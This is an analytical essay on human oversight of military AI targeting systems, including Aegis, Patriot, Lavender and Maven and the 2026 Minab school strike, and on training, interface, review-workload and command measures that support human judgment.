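Evidence from combat is messier than evidence from experiments because it comes from official investigators, leakers, military spokespeople and companies that sell the software, most of whom have an interest in who gets blamed. Two older failures are a useful starting point because investigators questioned the crews and published much of what they found.

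### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and was heading towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The cruiser fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

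Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the slightly narrower claim that Aegis provided accurate data, from which the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The system's recordings showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while people in the combat centre reported a descending aircraft with a military one.

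The inquiry thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the device that reads the codes pointed at the airfield. The large displays didn't show altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare numbers on a small screen over time, during a gun battle. Fogarty blamed much of the misreading on stress and the expectation of an attack. This is the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin hopes robots would avoid.

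Iran has always alleged that the ship's crew fired knowingly. The United States calls the attack a mistake, and in 1996 it agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting legal liability. By the American account, the crew had the final decision, the authority to hold fire, and accurate data on board, but they lacked time and had no quick way to see the one fact that would have contradicted their expectations.

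### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in March 2003 made the opposite mistake and trusted the system when it misidentified the returning jet as an anti-radar missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The classification rules covered anti-radar missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. Their battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the sky.

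On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person acted. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), when a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in order to be prepared. The system was still in auto-fire mode, so it launched.

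Nobody disputes that Patriots destroyed both aircraft or that the system had misclassified them. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, criticised an arrangement in which the system worked largely automatically and the army trained operators to trust it.

The *Vincennes* crew would probably have held fire if they had trusted their system's data more, and the Patriot crews might have if they had trusted theirs less. General advice to trust or distrust machines would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other. The crews needed answers to specific questions. The *Vincennes* crew needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing, and the Patriot crews needed to know whether any Iraqi missile would fly like the object they were tracking. A crew can answer such questions in a minute only if designers and trainers have thought of them beforehand.

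### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's recent targeting systems work on a different scale. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates how likely individuals are to belong to an armed group. Before the war in Gaza, Israeli officials were openly proud of the systems' speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machinery had produced 100 in a day.

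It is well established that the military used such systems during the war. In November 2023, the military described Gospel on its website as making recommendations to a human analyst, with the aim of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. This is an odd aim for a safeguard, because the two will match if the analyst always agrees with the machine, as well as if both are accurate.

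The most serious allegations come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, based on accounts from six intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed staff to adopt its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and had "zero added value as a human". The sources also said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

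If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly, even by the army's own definition of a militant. Checking each person's sex would catch only the women among them. No public record shows how many of these people Israel went on to attack because Lavender had marked them.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It told the *Guardian* that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives. The denial depends partly on what "identify" means, since a database that combines sources and ranks people can have much the same effect as a system that "identifies" them.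 The more substantial disagreement is about whether analysts examined each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. That month, the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack that began the war, had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they complied with the law.

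These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. One of Abraham's own sources said that the number of people on Lavender's list depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Choosing that threshold is a human judgment about how many mistakes to tolerate. If commanders have already decided to accept one wrong name in ten, they have little reason to spend long checking each name. And a careful officer with half an hour to review the target would still have approved a strike on a junior militant at home with ten relatives if the rules allowed it.

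So the 20 seconds may be less important than they seem. If the report is accurate, those officers had no real opportunity to judge, and if it is wrong, they had one but worked within limits that made approval the normal result. Either could have happened with or without automation bias. The data behind the lists is also in question. Hudson, in an opinion article, cites a Human Rights Watch warning that Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates. Analysts who worked from the same data could have spent longer on a file without discovering the gaps.

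### Twenty people and the Maven Smart System

The best-documented American equivalent is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with computer vision. Democracy Now! reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the project. Google later withdrew, and the data company Palantir took over. Maven now combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen, and staff can use it to plan a strike from start to finish.

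Maven's best-known achievement comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to research by Emelia Probasco that Kahn and colleagues cite, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This comparison of output doesn't establish whether the 20 questioned doubtful targets as well as the 2,000 did. Many of the 2,000 were presumably moving information from one system to another, work that can be cut without losing any judgment, but some of them would also have noticed something wrong in a file.

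Air Force Times reports Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Recognition software has improved a good deal since then, but the figures suggest that Maven saved time in those years mainly by handling information faster, since it recognized objects less accurately than people did.

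In February 2024 the United States struck targets in Iraq and Syria after an attack on an American base in Jordan. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. It was the first time the American military had said this about particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars and the *Independent* investigated the death of a student named Abdul-Rahman and suggest that he is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted air strike. Central Command accepts that it killed him by mistake. But the *Independent*'s *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that Central Command says it has "no way of knowing" whether AI-assisted targeting played a part in that strike.

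That answer is troubling even if AI had nothing to do with his death. If a command can't find out which tools influenced a strike, it can't learn whether they mislead its staff, and the person who approved the strike can't show what the screen displayed.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively, and its commander, Admiral Cooper, said that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

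Reports differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder writes that the model, Anthropic's Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A *New York Times* report carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven as a whole can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Anthropic was by then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models. Because the accounts conflict, the first-day figure of 1,000 is a better indication of the pace of targeting than of Claude's contribution.

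Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made the boldest claim about the time saved. In an interview that Democracy Now! quotes, he said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the new war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, assuming a 40-hour week, the work per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours to 2.4 minutes. Even if that person worked twelve hours a day for all fourteen days, each target would get about five minutes.

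Sankar sells the product, and planning a strike is only part of the work. Other people may have verified these targets years earlier or checked them again later. Although his figures don't measure how long anyone looked at a particular building, they show that planning no longer requires anyone to spend days on a target. Those days used to give people chances to notice a mistake even when nobody had scheduled a check.

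### Minutes per target

The effect of volume on review is simple to calculate. Suppose that a headquarters has three reviewers who each work eight hours a day and do nothing else. Together they have 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes. The time per target is

time per target = (reviewers × hours each × 60 minutes) ÷ number of targets.

| Targets a day | If one reviewer examines each target | If all three must examine each target |
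|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |

The staffing is hypothetical, and an armed force that expected 1,000 targets could assign more people. To keep 29 minutes per target, it would need 60 reviewers instead of three. A large military could do this, but it would lose some of the staff savings for which commanders value the software. At 20 seconds per target, the three reviewers could get through 4,320 targets in a day.

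A sensible headquarters would spend more time on the less clear cases. If 900 of the 1,000 targets were clear, such as missile launchers on live video, reviewers could spend 30 seconds on each of those and almost ten minutes on each of the other 100. But somebody has to decide which cases are clear before examining them. A fixed site that a military database has listed for years as a naval base would look like a clear case.

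### The school in Minab

The site in Minab, in southern Iran, was listed in that way. On the morning of 28 February, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school there while children were in class. No one has published a final count of the dead, and the reported figures differ. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A CNN report carried by KEYT cites the same media for a figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children.

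Within two weeks, American investigators reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible for the strike, which used a Tomahawk missile, according to a *New York Times* report of 11 March cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

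The reports agree that the military was using old information. The compound had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and American databases still listed it that way. Albergotti explains that a fixed site like this would have come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even Iranian business listings mentioned the school. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had only the current picture and the old label, they had little reason to doubt the label, because they would have needed earlier images to see that the walls were new.

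When the Defense Intelligence Agency's information on a target is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. But Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When the war began, the navy became a priority, and planners needed files that few people had been maintaining.

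Later reports give two explanations of why nobody corrected the record. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that senior officials saw repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence and ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed these warnings.

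Both accounts could be true, because the warnings may have been only about old files in general, while the note concerned this building. If the problem was the unseen note, the people who approved the strike lacked a fact they needed. But if officials ignored the warnings, they went ahead knowing they lacked such facts, which is much harder to excuse. The allegation rests on three anonymous sources.

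### What part AI played in Minab

Critics blamed AI within days. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, instead blamed people who had failed to update the target list. They thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images over time or searched the internet. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing tools had caused the error. None of the reports described here traces the false label to a model, and the label appears to be older than the language models now in Maven.

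AI may still have contributed. Software that speeds up planning also lets commanders attack more sites before anyone has updated the files, and people under pressure to get through a long list would be likely to cite "expediency." This explanation is plausible, but no inquiry has publicly established that Maven's speed led anyone to skip the check on this school. Commanders could also have used the hours they saved to verify old files. No one can say whether a slower campaign would have spared the school, since the compound might have been on a shorter list too.

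The claim that AI would have caught the error has a similar gap. The military had computer-vision tools that could compare images pixel by pixel. According to Albergotti, a human reviewer would usually request this comparison after noticing an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone did. A comparison that depends on such a request is not much use when the old label gives reviewers no reason to be suspicious.

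After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir changed the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. Officials say commanders still decide on strikes. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong label stays until a person changes it.

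### The inquiries and the disputed blame

Human Rights Watch argued in March that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war rather than "a blameless mistake", because the military had not taken all feasible precautions. Amnesty International said the American authorities could and should have known the building was a school.

In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which makes a guidance fault or a near miss unlikely. The missile went where people had sent it, and the error was in the target file, but they may not have known that children were inside. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as one of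 reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Recklessness requires more than carelessness, so evidence that officials saw the warnings and overrode them would support the finding much better than evidence of a lost note.

The White House and the State Department rejected the report and attacked the council behind it, but did not offer a competing account of the strike. Central Command had received the findings of the military's own investigation in April, but an official told CNN that the failures needed further examination because they went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections.

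Before the war, the Pentagon had also lost about 90% of its programme for reducing civilian harm, according to ProPublica. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one before officials refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. The Public's Radio reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had scaled back the office that Congress created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, and that he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" soon after the war began. No published evidence shows that a larger team would have found the school. But the team's main job was to look for such mistakes, and officers who heard Hegseth would have had good reason to think that no one would thank them for delaying a strike.

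### Who sets the pace

In all of these cases, a person had some part in the decision to attack or had chosen the settings under which a system could attack. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The cases support that view, but they give less support to the idea that the software is usually to blame. The *Vincennes* had correct data, and in Minab the error was in a database that people maintained. The Patriot's classification was wrong, but commanders had chosen the automatic mode and the training that went with it. If the reports are right, commanders had measured and accepted Lavender's errors.

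The time pressure came from different sources in these cases. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries believed that something was about to hit them, and if they had been right, waiting might have killed them. Attacks on a building in Gaza or a compound in Minab usually have no such deadline. There, most of the hurry came from how many targets commanders wanted to attack and how few or many people they assigned to check them. Shereshevsky worries that software removes a practical limit on lawful attacks. That worry applies to unlawful attacks too, because the same staff must find the mistakes in a longer list of targets.

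A high volume of targets also makes old data more dangerous. A reviewer with 29 minutes can look for an earlier photograph or call the analyst who knows the area, while one with 86 seconds must rely on the label. If the label is out of date, a second and third reviewer looking at the same screen will probably approve the target too. Commanders can fix most of this without changing the software, by attacking fewer sites, adding reviewers, or refusing to strike if nobody has checked the file recently. In Minab, an analyst had noticed the changes more than six years before the strike.

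## How can training, design and command support human judgment?

If the reports from Minab are right, an analyst's note that might have saved the school never reached the people who approved the strike. An officer at the last step can do little about such a failure, so many researchers look for measures that cover a system's whole life cycle. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues observe in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* that general principles about the human role now have to be put in practical terms.

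Bode went on to lead a project that tried to do this. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects 54 sets of practices from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. Its framework defines human agency as the capacity to do three things:

1. understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects where it will operate
2. deliberate and decide in time
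3. act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

The framework follows a system through nine stages: planning, research and development, procurement, testing, training, political and strategic decisions, operational command, tactical use, and review or retirement. Its main claim is that early choices limit later ones, so senior commanders may have less agency than they think. For example, if developers build a screen that shows only one option, a commander can't compare that option with others.

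The practices reflect what these 49 people think works, and the project did not measure whether any of the practices reduces mistakes. Armed forces already apply many of them to other equipment, which makes them easier to adopt. However, SIPRI (2025) cites earlier research which found that current ways of designing, training for and using military AI can reduce human agency.

### Deciding what to delegate

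*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people should make every moral decision, meaning any that affects human values such as safety or privacy. Machines may carry out these decisions. A guided torpedo only carries out a choice that people made before launch, whereas an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has some freedom to interpret its orders. No sharp boundary separates carrying out orders from interpreting them, so experts have to judge each case.

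Designers can divide the work in several ways. Van Diggelen and colleagues call these "team design patterns" and illustrate some of them with a surveillance drone that would invade people's privacy by flying low over them:

| Pattern | What the person does | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Watches the flight and chooses the height if civilians appear | Flies the survey until then |
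| Deciding in advance | Forbids low flight over civilians before the mission | Obeys the rule |
| Deciding in advance and again at the time | Sets the rule, then makes the final choice when it applies | Carries out the choice |
| Responding to an alert | Decides what to do once alerted | Recognises that the situation raises a moral question |
| Artificial morality | Supplies the values during development | Decides how high to fly |

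The first pattern requires someone to watch a mostly uneventful flight and be ready to take over at any moment. The fourth requires less attention from the operator, but nobody gets an alert if the drone fails to notice the civilians. The last breaks the rule that people make the moral decisions, although van Diggelen and colleagues concede that it may be the only feasible form of control for very capable machines in complex settings.

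Eight soldiers tried out an imagined mission in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill as they searched for victims of an explosion with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said that control mattered but should not mean approving many of a robot's actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also noticed that a robot with its camera 70 centimetres above the ground would miss things a standing person would see.

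The trial was too small to show which pattern leads to better decisions, and it measured how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. The complaint about approvals is still useful to designers, because a soldier who has to approve forty trivial movements may approve the next request just as quickly, even if it is to enter a family's home.

People can also lose skills when they delegate tasks to AI. The AutoPractices Project therefore recommends that planners ask, before development starts, whether routine use of a system would erode abilities that the force needs to keep.

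### Testing and approval

Nobody can test whether a supplier has provided "sufficient time to decide" until someone defines "sufficient". Boardman and McNeish present draft NATO requirements that turn the six dimensions of control into statements engineers can test. One is that a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project replaces the bracketed words with its own measurable criterion. For the warehouse strike, the criterion might have been that an officer must notice an out-of-date casualty estimate and cancel the strike within sixty seconds in 95% of trials.

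Managers can fill in the brackets with whatever figure the system already achieves, so someone outside the project should set the number, or at least approve it. The AutoPractices Project calls for independent audits and warns buyers not to rely only on test results from vendors or allies. It also says testers should be free to recommend against using a system at all.

Testers have to evaluate the people and the machine together. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest measuring whether people feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's behaviour ethical. The second measure deserves the most weight, because people can feel confident while making serious mistakes, as the Australian trainees did.

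One way to measure officers' judgment of AI recommendations is to plant wrong ones in a realistic exercise and count how many the officers catch. This takes many trials, because an officer who would catch only 55% of errors in the long run still has a 5% chance of catching five out of five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Catching thirty out of thirty gives similar grounds for believing that the officer's true rate is above 90%. Few armed forces could spare each officer for that long, so scoring whole units makes more sense.

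Approval of a system should specify the conditions in which it was tested. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system behaves acceptably given its design. The Goalkeeper naval gun, for instance, fires autonomously only at fast incoming missiles and only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. If no conditions are acceptable for a system, this approach amounts to a ban.

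Lawyers in states that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons under its Article 36. The Cove raises the question of whether decision-support software needs another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. An armed force may have to change models for reasons unrelated to performance, as when the US government terminated Anthropic's federal contract in February 2026. Fully reviewing every small patch would leave lawyers little time for important changes. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and repeat the legal review if the software's recommendations change noticeably.

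### Involving the users

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the 18th Airborne Corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Two years later the software was central to the corps's targeting. They recommend copying the corps's method, in which operators and software engineers develop the system together. They also want new tools in command centres during real operations so that engineers get realistic feedback.

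This is good advice for ammunition-resupply software, one of the paper's examples, but with targeting software, learning during real operations exposes civilians to the early mistakes. A headquarters could first run a targeting tool alongside its existing process and compare the results, without letting the tool influence strikes. This takes extra staff time because people have to do the work twice.

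Users have less influence over design when a force buys finished software. UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office have published voluntary guidelines for companies, partly to help governments buy responsibly. The AutoPractices Project suggests keeping several suppliers, since a force that depends on one has little leverage when its officers ask for a different interface.

### Limits and training

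People who deploy a system can limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will rather than replace it. Limits help by keeping the system within situations the user has thought about.

Duration matters because the area a moving target could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last located. A truck that moves at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After two hours it could be up to 60 kilometres away, and the area is about 11,300 square kilometres. A boundary stops the weapon from following the truck, but civilians can drive into the bounded area just as fast. Limiting the number of attacks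 ensures that someone looks at the first result before the same mistake can happen again. All these limits let some real targets escape.

Training should include practice with a system that fails. The AutoPractices Project recommends exercises with ambiguous cases and failures, and lessons on how to recognise and respond to a hacked or jammed system. Kahn and colleagues think that AI-specific training can reduce automation bias, although the cadets with more background in AI were no better at resisting wrong advice. Practice seems more promising than lectures. Instructors could freeze a data feed without telling anyone, as happened in the warehouse example, and see how long the officers take to notice.

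Too many planted failures in training could teach people to reject good advice. Soldiers in the Dutch trial said that trust is lost faster than it is gained. Instructors should therefore mix failures with correct recommendations that look odd, and count both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice as mistakes when scoring.

### Screens and second opinions

A good screen shows where a recommendation came from and how uncertain it is. The AutoPractices Project suggests showing the data points that made something a target, and offering several courses of action without nudging people towards one. Too much detail overwhelms people, so designers have to choose what to show. The date of each source should almost always be on the screen, since it takes up little space and would have warned the officer in the warehouse example. Explanations are less certain to help, because they may make people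 more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and concluded in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that interface design can support some characteristics of such work but not others. In a headquarters, interface design can't reduce the number of targets or make a commander welcome refusals.

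The officer can also record her own view of the evidence before she sees the software's answer. She then has something to compare the answer with, and the headquarters can count how often the software changes people's minds. All participants in the aircraft experiments worked in this order, so the results don't show how much it helped. The method is harder to apply in targeting. If software picks one truck out of thousands, the officer knows as soon as she sees the picture that the software flagged it. Mixing in some trucks that the software did not pick would fix this, but officers would have more pictures to review.

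Bode (2026) told a UN meeting in June that users need to be able to cross-check a system's outputs against other data and intelligence, and to contest them through channels that reach the people who built and tested it. Cross-checking works best when the checkers are independent. If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong targets and work independently, only 9% will get past both. But if the second copies the first one's verdict half of the time, almost 20% will get past both (0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)). The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict.

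### Workload and the power to refuse

Reviewers need a limit on how much they review. At a minimum of twenty minutes per target, the headquarters with three reviewers could approve at most 72 targets a day. Any others would have to wait unless the commander found another reviewer. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that the software people work on already measures their cognitive load, so a command could use those measurements to send decisions to people who still have the capacity to make them. But a commander could also use them to rank officers by speed, which would defeat the purpose. A cap is also useless if the commander can waive it on busy days, when it is needed.

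Finally, an officer must be able to refuse or abort. The AutoPractices Project recommends ways to slow down, override or switch off a system, and "tactical patience" in deciding how fast to use it. A headquarters could let each approval expire after an hour unless someone has rechecked the target, so that doing nothing cancels the strike. It could also require written reasons for both approvals and refusals, because if only refusals need a reason, a tired officer can save herself work by approving.

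### Logs and near misses

After an attack, reviewers need a record of what the system displayed and what people did in response. The AutoPractices Project compares such records to aircraft black boxes and suggests that they could document what happened during use or how the people involved saw it, not necessarily the technical data. US Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether AI had played a part in a fatal strike. A record of which tools its staff had used would have given it a way to check.

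Boardman and McNeish recommend debriefings that cover how people used the system as well as whether it worked. These matter most just after a system enters service, after retraining, and when the system moves to a new environment. They also want ways for people to report misuse, ethical concerns or a loss of human control. Reports of near misses are especially valuable. If staff catch nine wrong targets for every one they strike, they have nine chances to find a fault in the software before it kills anyone. Staff will report these cases only if they don't expect to be punished.

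Somebody has to be responsible for answering each report by a deadline, because filing it is not enough, as the unread note about Minab suggests. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) proposes four connected loops, for governance, design, development and operation. Each larger loop sets rules for the smaller ones and uses feedback from them.

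Heijnen and colleagues give the example of a base in a city where suicide bombers drive explosive-laden cars at the gate. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that can fire automatically within a set zone after a guard has given the order, but there isn't enough space to keep the base's own personnel out of the zone. Suppose a guard stops a gun just before it shoots a colleague. The guards can redraw the zone the same day. Over the following weeks, developers can test how well the guns recognise people on foot, and designers can reconsider whether a guard has enough time to intervene. The defence ministry may eventually have to decide whether such guns belong in cities. Heijnen and colleagues observe that many current efforts, such as committees and debates, concern this outermost loop. But these are often one-time exercises, and they consider feedback on particular systems only when events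 in society prompt it.

### Five draft procedures for a ninety-second decision

The Australian commander who had ninety seconds to approve an ally's recommendation at 02:47 had to invent a procedure on the spot. The Cove offers five drafts for units to adapt:

- **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of its data. The commander acknowledges each before approving.
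- **Flags.** Staff flag a recommendation if the training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has recently changed. A flag doesn't stop the strike, but it requires fuller records and can trigger a review.
- **A second authority.** Another officer must agree if, for example, the expected civilian harm passes a threshold or the recommendation comes from a partner.
- **A legal script.** The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the evidence identifies a lawful target without the AI, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
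- **A review afterwards.** The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks and any flags, and passes the record up the chain.

At 02:47, the legal officer has thirty seconds for the five questions, or six seconds each. The answer to the first is probably no, because the ally's analysts built the whole file and the commander has no separate evidence. The draft doesn't specify what should happen after a "no". A unit that adopts it should decide beforehand that a "no" rules out the strike, except perhaps when people are under attack.

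The second authority is the most valuable of the five measures, since the flags mostly change the paperwork and the review comes too late for this target. But units would set a maximum wait for the second officer's answer. If the strike goes ahead when that time runs out, the rule provides no protection in the rushed cases it is meant for. The call and response might help because a commander who has to say aloud that the data came from a partner may think to ask how the partner checked it.

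The Cove also recommends that the defence department publish a standard for every combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. Its five phases, three tempos and three roles would require 45 standards, none of which it provides. The five procedures are also untested proposals, but units could test them at little expense. They could run the same scenario with and without the procedures, make some of the AI's recommendations wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones commanders approve.

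### Fighting a faster enemy

The most common objection to these measures is that they slow a force down while its enemy speeds up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a good case for speed. They want software to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes so that aircraft can respond to new needs. They also point out that large staffs and rigorous processes did not prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or of a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

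The objection is strongest when a force faces imminent attack. A guard at the gate can't consult a second reviewer while a car accelerates towards him. In such cases people have to do their thinking beforehand, by choosing the zone, testing the gun and clearing bystanders.

The argument that human review takes too long is much weaker for planned strikes. A ten-minute review adds about 0.2% to a 72-hour cycle. With many targets, the reviews mainly require more staff, since different people can do them at the same time. Ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets a day would take 21 full-time reviewers. If software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, adding those reviewers would bring the total to 41, about 2% of the original staff. This comparison is rough, because the exercise behind the 20-person figure may not have involved 1,000 targets a day. Still, it suggests that armed forces can review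 targets carefully if they assign a small share of the staff freed by the software to do it.

Some targets escape during the ten-minute review, and some of them go on to kill people. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) recommends examining the perceived "need for speed" alongside the problems in how people interact with such systems. Commanders could start by recording how often a review lets a target escape and how often it stops a mistake, since they need both numbers to judge whether the delay is worth it.

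### Losing the link

Any measure that depends on contact with the machine fails when communications are jammed. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the final stage of flight.

Testing, training and setting limits still work when a system will act without supervision, because they happen before launch. Boardman and McNeish present a draft NATO requirement that a system give people enough information to understand the likely situation during any unsupervised period. If the target is a radar on a truck, this might be a map of where the truck could go in that time.

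The force also has to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its crew. If it always turns back, the enemy can protect any target with jammers, but if it always continues, it may strike hours after the crew last saw the target. It is better to decide by how long ago the crew last saw the target. If a pilot has picked out a truck and loses the link twenty seconds before impact, a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour will move less than 170 metres in that time, and the pilot's judgment about it is probably still good. When a munition has searched alone for two hours, no pilot has judged the target it chooses. Commanders could therefore allow weapons to continue for a short time after losing contact, and for longer at sea than near a village. Some missions will fail as a result, and an enemy who learns the time limit will try to outlast it.

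### When procedures become routine

Any procedure can become a habit. After two hundred strikes, a commander may acknowledge an AI system's confidence score without thinking about it. People who contributed to the AutoPractices Project warned that staff may use legal and ethical checklists mainly to get a system delivered. Evidence from civilian work gives some reason to expect oversight to get worse with time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which reports on workshops where experts checked an AI system's grading of tests, cites earlier research suggesting that the frustrations of such work may intensify over longer periods.

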